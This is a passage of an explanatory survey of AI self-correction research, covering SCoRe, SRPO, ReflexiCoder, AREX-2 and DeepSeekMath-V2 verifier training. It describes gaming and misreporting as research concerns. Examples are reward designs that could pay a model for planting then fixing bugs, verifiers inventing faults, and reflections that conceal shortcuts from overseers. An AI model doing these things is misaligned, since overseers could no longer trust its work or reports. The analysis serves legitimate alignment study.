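| Self-Refine, critic may stop at once | 53.0% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 21.4% |
| Self-Refine, critic told to require two revisions | 58.0% | 82.3% | 85.4% | 21.1% |

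Where a vote was possible, neither approach was clearly better. The more persistent version of Self-Refine beat the vote by four questions on GPQA-Diamond and lost by eight on BabyVision. On HLE-Verified, where there was no vote, it gained ten questions out of 100 and matched the method that reads eight answers. Its critic also had a more demanding prompt, so the extra rounds may not fully explain its results.

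The third row compares judging answers with counting them at a larger scale. On BabyVision the two methods tie. On GPQA-Diamond, having Claude read the eight answers and write a final one scored about six points lower than counting them, and also lower than taking a single answer. A strong model can evidently still lose accuracy by judging answers instead of counting them, although scoring below a single answer is odd enough that a technical fault might be responsible.

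*ATLAS* presents a system of the same name in which one model requests independent answers one at a time, reads them and decides when it has enough evidence to write the final answer. The system scored 85.9% on GPQA-Diamond at $0.35 per question, compared with $0.97 for reading a fixed set of eight answers. When the correct option was not in the majority, where a vote would normally fail, it still chose correctly 36.7% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, it answered only five more questions correctly than the vote did.

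In *CoRefine* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026), the model still revises its answers, but the decision to retry is based on its confidence in each token rather than on what it writes. A small trained network uses these confidence levels to select whether the model stops, checks its reasoning or tries another approach. On competition mathematics, this was about as accurate as votes over many more answers, with an average of 2.7 rounds. The headline 190-fold saving is relative to a vote over 512 answers (512 / 2.7 ≈ 190). Most of a vote's gain comes from its first few answers, so a vote over about three would be a much harder baseline to beat at equal compute.

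*SPIRAL* (2026) compares methods at fixed token budgets and finds that extending a single line of reasoning can stop helping while adding more votes still helps. Recursive self-aggregation gained more than voting as the number of parallel answers grew. In this method, the model reads several of its independent answers, writes new ones that combine them, and repeats the process. This still relies on the model's judgement, but the model can compare several different attempts instead of reviewing only one.

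## Training models to correct themselves: SCoRe and later methods

Most of the models in the experiments described so far had not been trained to revise their own answers. Researchers prompted them to revise, and on reasoning tasks the result was often worse than the first answer. The alternative is to train the model to revise better. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SCoRe, one of the first to produce a clear gain from correction without outside feedback.

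SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. The trained model answers a question, then receives a fixed instruction to rewrite its solution and correct any errors. It does this without writing a critique first. Training uses an answer key to calculate the rewards, but the model has no key after training.

In one example, $n$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ is divided by 7. The model's first attempt multiplies 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. Before multiplying, its second attempt replaces 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The product is then 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, and the model correctly gives the remainder as 3.

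### Why copying good corrections fails

The simplest way to train a model is imitation, in which researchers collect examples of good behaviour and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce the same text. Kumar and colleagues collected pairs of attempts by Gemini 1.5 Flash at problems from MATH and tried two kinds of imitation. STaR kept only the pairs in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT matched wrong answers with right answers that the model had written separately for the same problem. They also tried a version of each method with extra examples in which both answers were right.

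The table gives the results on 500 test problems. The fix and break rates are calculated from the shares of all problems that changed.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
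| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

In plain STaR, the first answer in every example is wrong, so the examples don't train the model to keep a right one. Adding right-to-right examples fixes that but makes the model change its answers too rarely. When they were added to Pair-SFT's training data, none of the 500 answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

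A second problem with imitation is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and the trained model makes different ones. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. On code, Pair-SFT likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%, but when the model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

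### Why rewarding the second answer isn't enough

Reinforcement learning solves the second problem, because the model practises on its current mistakes. So Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious version, letting the model answer twice and rewarding a correct second answer. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model had learned to give a good first answer and then repeat it.

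A model can earn full reward on the training problems by fixing its mistakes on the second attempt, or by learning to get those problems right on the first and repeating its answers. Repeating an answer is easy to learn. The difference appears only on new problems, where a model that learned to repeat its answers makes mistakes it hasn't learned to fix. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse".

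### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe prevents the collapse by training in two stages. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of the two attempts, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first stage maximises the average of

$$r_2 - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The first attempts therefore have to stay about as weak as they were, and the model can earn more only by writing better second attempts. This looks wasteful, but it breaks the habit of repeating the first answer.

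The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. The second attempt now earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

with $\alpha = 10$. Leaving out a small penalty for straying from the original model, the rewards are as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
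| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model gets six of ten problems right on its first attempt. With the bonus, its second attempts earn 6 points in total if it repeats every answer, 17 if it corrects just one wrong answer, and −5 if it just changes one right answer to a wrong one. Without the bonus, the totals would be 6, 7 and 5, so correcting an answer would earn only slightly more than repeating all ten.

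SCoRe trains each attempt only on that attempt's own reward. A deliberately wrong first answer therefore earns nothing, even if the model then gets the 11 points shown in the table for correcting it.

### How much SCoRe gained

On MATH, the model's second attempt was 4.4 points better than its first after SCoRe training. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points is the difference between this gain and the 11.2 points the model lost on its second attempt before SCoRe training. That loss depends on the prompt, since the same model lost only one point with Self-Refine's prompts.

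Much of SCoRe's final score also comes from better first answers. Reinforcement learning on single answers, with no practice in correcting, raised first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%. SCoRe reached 64.4% on its second attempt, 2.6 points higher, or 13 more problems out of 500. The model trained on single answers fell to 59.4% when asked to revise.

The effect was larger on code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval without showing it any test results. Its score rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, as it fixed 32% of its wrong answers and broke 6% of its correct ones. Without this training, the model's score rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

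SCoRe also outperformed repeated sampling. With a budget of 32 answers per MATH problem, a majority vote over 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while a vote over 16 answers, each revised once, gained 10.5. So, unlike the prompted loops in Mirzaei's experiments, a model trained to revise can gain more from revising an answer than from sampling another.

Both stages seem to matter, although the evidence is limited. The final score was 3.0 points (15 problems) lower without the first stage and 1.8 points (9 problems) lower without the bonus.

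Kumar and colleagues also let the models make ten attempts at each MATH problem. The untrained model never did better than on its first attempt, and Pair-SFT stopped improving after the second. SCoRe improved slightly after the second and then levelled off. If its fix and break rates had stayed constant, its accuracy would have risen to about 68% on the third attempt and eventually to 86%. The training covered only two attempts, and Kumar and colleagues think later answers soon become unlike anything the model saw in training. The model had probably also fixed the easier errors by then.

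### Telling the model that it was wrong

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the collapse more simply by telling the model when its answer was wrong. Repeating a rejected answer earns no reward, so the model has to try something else. The training needs no second stage or bonus.

They trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions, allowing between one and five attempts at each. A right answer on any attempt scored 1 point, a wrong answer in the correct format scored −0.5, and anything else scored −1. They trained a second copy with the same rewards but only one attempt per question. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, where the models were also told after each attempt whether it was wrong.

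| Training | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts | 45.6% | 52.5% |
| One attempt | 42.3% | 43.2% |

The model trained to retry fixed about 13% of its wrong answers on the second attempt, compared with under 2% for the other model. Accuracy reached 53.8% with four attempts, so most of the gain came from the first retry.

These results depend on an outside check of each answer at the time of use, so the natural comparison is with fresh attempts, which Chung and colleagues didn't test. The ordinary model's second attempt helped so little that the model may have been repeating itself, as small coding models do when they can see a failed program. Asking it the question again from scratch might have produced many more correct answers.

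The feedback can also replace some of the model's reasoning. In the paper's sample conversation, the model narrows a problem down to two possible answers, 140/3 and 14, and picks 140/3. After being told that this is wrong, it picks 14, which is right.

The training may not have improved first attempts. The model scored about two points higher on average in the paper's single-attempt comparison, but that lead came from two very small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It scored lower on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

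### ReflexiCoder: one reflection, every time

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason, write a program, write a reflection on possible bugs and improvements, and revise the program, all in one response. The model may add more reflections, each followed by another revision. Tests score every version during training, but in use the model gets no test results or other outside feedback.

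The reward has several parts. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. For the rest, with $n$ reflections and with $r_0$ and $r_n$ for the scores of the first and last programs, the reward is

$$R = 1 + P(n)\,\big(0.5\,T + E(n)\big), \qquad E(n) = \frac{[\text{last program is good enough}]}{n} + \frac{r_n - r_0}{\max(1,\, n-1)}$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the last program passes every test, plus or minus a smaller term for improvement from version to version. $P(n)$ is 1 for up to five reflections and shrinks after that.

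If we ignore the smaller term, a program that is correct from the start earns 2.5 points with one reflection and 2.0 with two, so the reward strongly favours reflecting once and stopping. A program that starts with a score of 0 and becomes correct after one reflection earns 3.5, one point more than if it had been correct from the start. If this reward applies to the whole response, as it usually does in this kind of training, the model could earn more by introducing a bug and then fixing it. SCoRe's separate rewards for each attempt rule this out.

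The table compares the untrained model with ReflexiCoder. "Without reflection" means the prompt doesn't ask for a reflection, and ReflexiCoder then doesn't write one.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | ReflexiCoder without reflection | ReflexiCoder with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

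Most of ReflexiCoder's gain appears even when the model doesn't reflect. On LiveCodeBench, training added 14.5 points without reflection, and reflection added another 1.9. Practice in debugging seems mainly to have taught the model to write better programs on the first attempt. Any reinforcement learning on code would have produced some of that improvement, but ReflexiCoder scored an average of 5.2 points higher on three harder benchmarks than a version Jiang and colleagues trained with rewards based only on whether its programs passed or failed.

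The experiment can't show whether gains continue over several rounds of reflection, because the model almost never does a second. It wrote exactly one reflection on all 164 HumanEval tasks and on 1,139 of the 1,140 in BigCodeBench. The paper calls this disciplined, but it also means the model doesn't decide whether a program needs further review. Responses with a reflection averaged about 2,200 tokens on HumanEval, compared with 3,500 without one and 4,200 for the untrained model, because the reasoning before the first program became much shorter.

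### SRPO: learning from the reflection, then dropping it

The methods above reward an attempt as a whole, so the model doesn't learn which step was wrong. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses written reflections to give a more detailed signal.

1. The model attempts a problem and learns the outcome.
2. It writes a reflection of two to five bullet points on what went wrong or right.
3. It answers the problem again from the original prompt, without the reflection.
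4. A second copy of the model, the "teacher", has the reflection at the top of its prompt. It doesn't write an answer. It reads the new answer token by token and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each one.

The reward for token $a_t$ is

$$\log p_{\text{with reflection}}(a_t) - \log p_{\text{without reflection}}(a_t)$$

For example, if the reflection raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4. Training then subtracts the answer's average reward from each token's reward. The model learns to write as if it had read the reflection, so after training it needs no reflection or outside feedback.

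On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B reached 73.3% with SRPO, 70.2% with SCoRe and 68.0% with standard reinforcement learning. These are averages over five runs, but SRPO's lead over standard training is less than two of the 30 problems.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reflections matters, by giving the teacher different text during training.

| Text in the teacher's prompt | AIME 2024 | WebShop |
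|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| A reflection on a different problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| The right reflection, words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| The right reflection, sentences shuffled | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Only whether the attempt was right | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Fixed general advice | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| The right reflection | 73.3% | 64.7% |

The mismatched reflections are a good control because they come from the same model and have the same format and nearly the same length. They helped no more than having no reflection, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

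It is less clear which part of the content helps. The paper's example of a matched reflection, about the area of a triangle, gives the base, height and formula, then works out the answer, 6. A teacher given the answer will assign higher probability to tokens that lead to it, whether or not the reflection contains a useful diagnosis. A control in which the teacher received only the right answer would separate the effect of the answer from that of the diagnosis.

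Two of the results are also odd. Reordering two to five bullet points removed most of the benefit, even though it leaves nearly all their information intact. With no reflection, the teacher and the model have the same prompt, so by the formula every reward should be zero and accuracy should stay at its reported starting level of 45.0%. The paper reports 65.8%, which means this version learned from something the formula doesn't include.

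Models trained with SRPO can still refine their answers in a loop at inference time. On AIME 2024, each round of self-refinement raised their accuracy by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 1.2 for models trained with standard reinforcement learning, and accuracy reached 78.5% after three rounds. A gain of 1.8 points is about half a problem, and the paper did not compare self-refinement with repeated sampling.

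### AREX-2: hours of revision

Few of these experiments go beyond a handful of rounds. In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent that keeps improving its work for hours. They had a teacher agent work on machine-learning and programming tasks, with a score after every submission, then trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the runs that ended with a high score. They used no reward during training and relied on the selection of runs instead. That selection depends only on the final score and on following the rules of the task, so a selected run can include failures and dead ends.

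This approach failed in SCoRe's experiments, but the conditions are easier here. During training, the model reads the failed steps but learns to imitate only the steps that made progress, such as finding the cause of a failure or changing strategy. The model also sees a score after each submission, so it doesn't have to judge for itself whether a revision helped.

When scores were available during use, AREX-2 kept improving for hours. On 188 open-ended programming problems from a benchmark called Frontier-CS, it averaged 54.4 points after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five, gaining 2.2 points in the last hour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, stopped improving at 44.7 after two hours. These figures count the best submission so far, so they can't fall, and repeated tries alone would raise them somewhat. Qian and colleagues didn't compare AREX-2 with an agent that started afresh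 several times.

Without scores, AREX-2 also improved on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. Accuracy rose from 64.8% with an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0% with 143. The agent decided for itself whether to accept an answer, refine it or start again. But it could read new web pages as it went, so the task differs from rethinking a mathematics answer without new information.

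Qian and colleagues argue that the skill transferred from programming to research, because AREX-2 scored more than 12 points higher than an earlier model trained on the same research data. But the two models also differ in size, with 122 billion weights in the earlier one and 27 billion in AREX-2. MLE-bench Lite, a set of machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. Given the same guidance documents and the same number of rounds, the model won medals in 68.2% of runs before training and 81.8% after it. The documents also mattered, since the untrained model won medals in only 28.8% of runs without them and with fewer rounds.

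### Agent-Reflex: recovering from faulty tools

Another difficulty for agents that use outside services is that the feedback itself can be wrong or missing. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 responses from software tools, of which 24,510 were errors, such as timeouts. They then built 557 simulated services that sometimes return the same kinds of error.

Nine models attempted tasks in these services. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote short recovery rules for each service. Dong and colleagues used the rules to create training examples. For some, they returned the agent to the point just before its first mistake, added the relevant rule to its prompt and let it continue. If it then completed the task, they deleted the rule and trained the model on the rest, so that it learned to recover without being given the rule.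 Other examples restarted the task from the beginning or included a correction from a simulated user.

A final stage used reinforcement learning, with some attempts made in services that returned errors. The main reward was for completing the task. As in SRPO, a copy of the model with access to the recovery rules also scored each token.

In use, the agent has no written rules, but it still receives feedback from tools and from users who correct it. On five benchmarks of tool use, Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 40.2 for the untrained model alone and 44.7 with Reflexion. Reflexion changes no weights, so the comparison with it mostly shows the value of training. The best of the other trained 8-billion-weight models scored 53.6.

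On one set of customer-service tasks, the trained agent's score still fell from 62.1% to 38.4% when the tools returned errors. Its average score across faulty tools and difficult users was 45.9%. Removing the examples that resumed just before a mistake lowered that average to 41.3%, and removing the token scores lowered it to 43.7%. Dong and colleagues measured whether the agent completed its tasks, but not whether it kept improving over repeated rounds.

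### Reflections as evidence for overseers

Shinn and colleagues hoped that written reflections would make agents easier to oversee, for example by letting a person check what an agent intended before it used a tool. This works only if the agent writes reflections and they are reasonably accurate accounts of what happened, and training can undermine both conditions.

Several of these methods produce models that don't write out their reflections. A model trained with SCoRe goes straight from one solution to the next. SRPO and Agent-Reflex use written lessons during training and then remove them, which saves tokens but leaves the lessons only in the weights, where people can't read them. ReflexiCoder still writes a reflection, but its rewards depend on the format and the test results, so a vague or mistaken explanation isn't penalised if the final program passes.

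Some training methods can reward a mistaken explanation. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a version of Experiential Reinforcement Learning in which the model fails, writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the retry succeeds, the reflection receives the same reward as the retry. In Reflexion's example of the mug and the desk lamp, this method would have rewarded the whole note, including its wrong diagnosis.

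Two annotators judged roughly 70% of 100 SRPO reflections to be effective, meaning that they were specific to the problem and the model could act on them. These ratings measure usefulness, so they also don't establish whether a reflection is a true account of how the model arrived at its answer.

Penalties could also make reflections less informative. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a reflection admits to a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. It would be safer to penalise the shortcut itself, using evidence from the model's actions, and to keep the reflection out of the reward.

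This risk comes from training. The original Reflexion method doesn't change the model's weights, so writing a reflection can't teach the model to conceal anything, although the model may have learned to do so in earlier training.

When an agent admits a problem in its reflection, the problem is worth investigating. But the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong, so an overseer also needs the log of what the agent did.

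## Training the critic: DeepSeekMath-V2

SCoRe and most later training methods reward a model for its final answer, so they don't penalise a mistaken critique if the answer is right. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reward accurate criticism directly in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a large model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, looks for faults in them and revises them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in November 2025.

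### Why proofs need a critic

A program can check a final answer against a key, but a correct answer can come from wrong reasoning. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. Rewarding correct answers would reinforce this method. Many problems also ask for a proof instead of a final answer, so there are no final answers to compare by majority vote.

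Models trained mainly on final answers do have this weakness. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on two sets of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions with a checkable answer, but earned only 20.4% of the marks on the proof problems. Its proofs often contained circular reasoning or unjustified simplifications.

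A proof assistant such as Lean avoids the difficulty by checking every logical step mechanically, but someone first has to write the proof in Lean's formal language. DeepSeek wanted a critic that could read ordinary mathematical prose.

### Learning to mark a proof

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, and mathematicians marked a random sample of them on a three-point scale:

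- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and then gives a score. It has no reference solution to compare with. Reinforcement learning rewards it for a score $s'$ close to the mathematicians' score $s$:

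$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof worth 0 therefore earns 0.5. A review in the wrong format earns nothing.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with faults that don't exist, and still earn the full reward. Such a review doesn't help a model revise the proof.

### A second check for invented faults

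To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians mark the reviews as well, and trained another model to do the same. They call it a meta-verifier. It gives a review 0 if every fault listed is invented and 0.5 if only some are. A review gets 1 if all its faults are real, its description of the proof is accurate and its score fits the faults. The verifier's reward becomes a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

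A review that correctly gives a proof 0.5, but for an entirely invented reason, used to earn 1 and now earns 0. If the review instead lists one real fault and one invented fault, it earns 0.5.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier rated the reviews, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so new ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

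The second check also covers only the faults a review lists, so under its rubric a review that lists none passes, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missed faults lower only the score term. Approving a proof worth 0 earns the verifier nothing, but approving one worth 0.5 still earns 0.5. The rewards therefore penalise a missed minor fault less than an invented one.

### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

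The trained verifier can mark new proofs, so it can supply the reward for training a proof writer. But Shao and colleagues found that when the writer produced a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Untrained models have the same trouble judging their own answers.

They therefore made the writer follow each proof with a review in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

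$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the second check's mark for the self-assessment.

Suppose the proof has a small gap and is worth 0.5. The proof earns 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the writer points out the gap and scores the proof 0.5, the assessment earns the full 0.24, for a total of 0.62. If the writer calls the proof perfect, the assessment earns 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, for a total of 0.50. The table shows the results of the formula for other cases.

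| Proof is worth | Writer's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, no faults | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented fault | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real fault | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with the real fault | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0 |

The writer always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest for repairing the fault before submitting. It also loses some reward for rating a proof lower than it deserves. Because the proof's score makes up about three-quarters of the reward, the writer can't do well by submitting bad proofs and criticising them accurately.

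### How verifier and writer improve each other

As the proof writer improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, and a single review is more likely to miss them. These hard-to-check proofs are useful for training the verifier, but they need correct marks. Marking them by hand is slow, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking.

1. The verifier reviews each new proof several times.
2. Whenever a review reports faults, the model checks several times whether they are real, and a majority decides.
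3. If enough of the harshest reviews survive, the proof gets their score. If no review found a real fault, it gets 1. In unclear cases the researchers discard the proof or pass it to a mathematician.

This works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. The procedure completely replaced human marking in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with experts' judgements.

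In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then started the writer from the verifier's weights. The next verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The final system is a single model that plays every role, so if it can't recognise some kind of error, even repeated reviews will miss it. The flawed proof will get a score of 1, and training will teach both roles to accept the error. Training against a model judge also rewards the writer for producing flawed proofs that the judge accepts.

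### Sixty-four proofs, sixty-four reviews each

For the hardest problems, the finished model runs a large search.

1. It writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of them with eight of its reviews, picked at random but with priority for those that report faults.
4. It rewrites the proof once for each review and adds the new versions to the pool.
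5. It returns to step 2, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

Each round produces 512 new proofs. If each also gets 64 reviews, a round takes 32,768 reviews, and a full search for one problem takes more than half a million.

The many reviews make up for the weakness of each one. If each review has a 10% chance of catching an error, and the reviews are independent, 64 of them have a 99.9% chance of catching it. But false alarms also add up. If each review has a 1% chance of inventing a fault, a perfect proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Without the training against invented faults, a search like this would often reject good proofs.

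Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs from three contests.

| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12, and the other with minor errors | 98.3% |

The two olympiad results are at gold-medal level. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score that year was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real faults in its own proof, so a user would have known not to trust the proof.

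### Refinement or more sampling?

The contest results don't show how much the revisions contributed, because the search also generates many proofs and selects among them. Another experiment by Shao and colleagues partly separates these effects. The model made 32 independent attempts at each of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist and revised each attempt up to seven times.

The average final proof improved substantially as the model made more revisions. This gain comes from refinement alone, since it involves no selection. Choosing the proof that the model scored highest out of the 32 raised the result considerably further, through sampling and selection. The experiment didn't compare revisions with fresh proofs using equal compute, and the marks came from the model's own verifier. Part of the benefit of revising is also that it gives the model more room to write, because the model can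 produce at most 128,000 tokens at a time and often recognised faults that it had no space left to fix.

Qu and colleagues tested the DeepSeekMath loop on QED-Nano, a much smaller model with 4 billion weights, which had learned partly from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs. They compared it with recursive self-aggregation, which combines several proofs into new ones without critiques. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs.

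| Method | Average grade | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single proof | 40.0% | 93,690 |
| DeepSeekMath loop | 54.0% | 1,605,879 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 56.9% | 2,045,764 |

The loop of written critiques clearly improved the proofs, at 17 times the cost. A person who read a sample of the proofs found that the loop mainly repaired serious but fixable mistakes. Aggregation, which combines several attempts, scored slightly higher than the loop and used about a quarter more tokens, but its score varied by about 6 points between runs, so the two methods may be equally good.

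The loop can also lower scores on questions where only the final answer counts, not the proof. QED-Nano's score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. Qu and colleagues explain that the strict reviews rejected solutions that reached the right answer but skipped details. The same loop raised the score of another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 61.5% to 69.8%.

*Reasoning Cache* (2026) provides some evidence that training matters more for critique loops than for aggregation. In its method, a model reasons for a while, summarises its progress, throws away the full reasoning and continues from the summary. Wu, Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to do this, then tested it with both critique loops and aggregation on questions from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition with checkable answers.

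| Model | DeepSeekMath loop | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 57.5% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| Trained with summaries | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Trained with summaries and also using them during the test | 74.6% | 75.4% |

The original model did almost 9 points worse with critiques than with aggregation, but the last version did about equally well with both. The training taught the model to reason from text it had written earlier, rather than to criticise specifically. That skill may be much of what a critique loop requires.

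*OProver* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison between refinement and sampling. It describes a model that writes formal proofs in Lean and revises them using the checker's error messages. The researchers fixed the total budget and varied how they split it between longer chains of revision and independent starts. On most benchmarks, results kept improving up to 16 rounds per chain, but on PutnamBench, the hardest, about eight rounds worked best. A model's reviews are less exact than Lean's error messages, so a loop that relies on them might do best with shorter chains.

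Strong results don't always require revision. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the Nomos system achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by writing solutions in parallel, scoring them and choosing among them, without revising any in response to feedback.

### Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline

A few months before DeepSeekMath-V2, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried a similar loop without training anything. They used one existing model for every role, with different prompts.

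The model writes a solution and improves it once before any review. It then checks the solution step by step as a verifier and writes a bug report listing critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, which leave a step without enough support. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken findings, which serves the same purpose as DeepSeek's second check. It then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five reviews, and stops if serious faults persist.

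With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025. In earlier tests by MathArena, an independent project, each model chose the best of its 32 solutions to each problem, and the three models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. That baseline already includes repeated sampling, but Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure as many times as they needed and didn't match its compute to the baseline's.

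In their first experiments with Gemini, they also suggested induction for one problem and analytic geometry for another. Later runs solved both without these hints but took more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares, which is false, and the loop never corrected this error.

Some of the improvement probably came from extra reasoning tokens. Gemini could use at most 32,768 per call and almost always ran out on its first attempt, so the next step let it continue.

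The best evidence for the pipeline comes from MathArena, which ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code came out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% alone. The same procedure helped early versions of QED-Nano only modestly, which suggests that a model must already be a fairly good critic to benefit much.

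### Proofs in late 2026

AI systems now work on research problems as well as contests, and many use a loop of proof, critique and revision, which *Turing Agent* (2026) describes as an increasingly common design. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, for example, has separate components for writing, verifying and revising. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, a set of questions whose answers mathematicians had found in their own research but not yet published.

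The check for invented faults is also used to review papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OSVerify found an error in a number theory paper after Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra had found none in 12 rounds. With GPT-6 Astra, it found mistakes in each of 11 preprints from OpenAI. Liu works on these agents and selected the cases, so these results don't show how often OSVerify succeeds in general.

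Some errors still go uncaught before release. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu notes that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised another fourteen.

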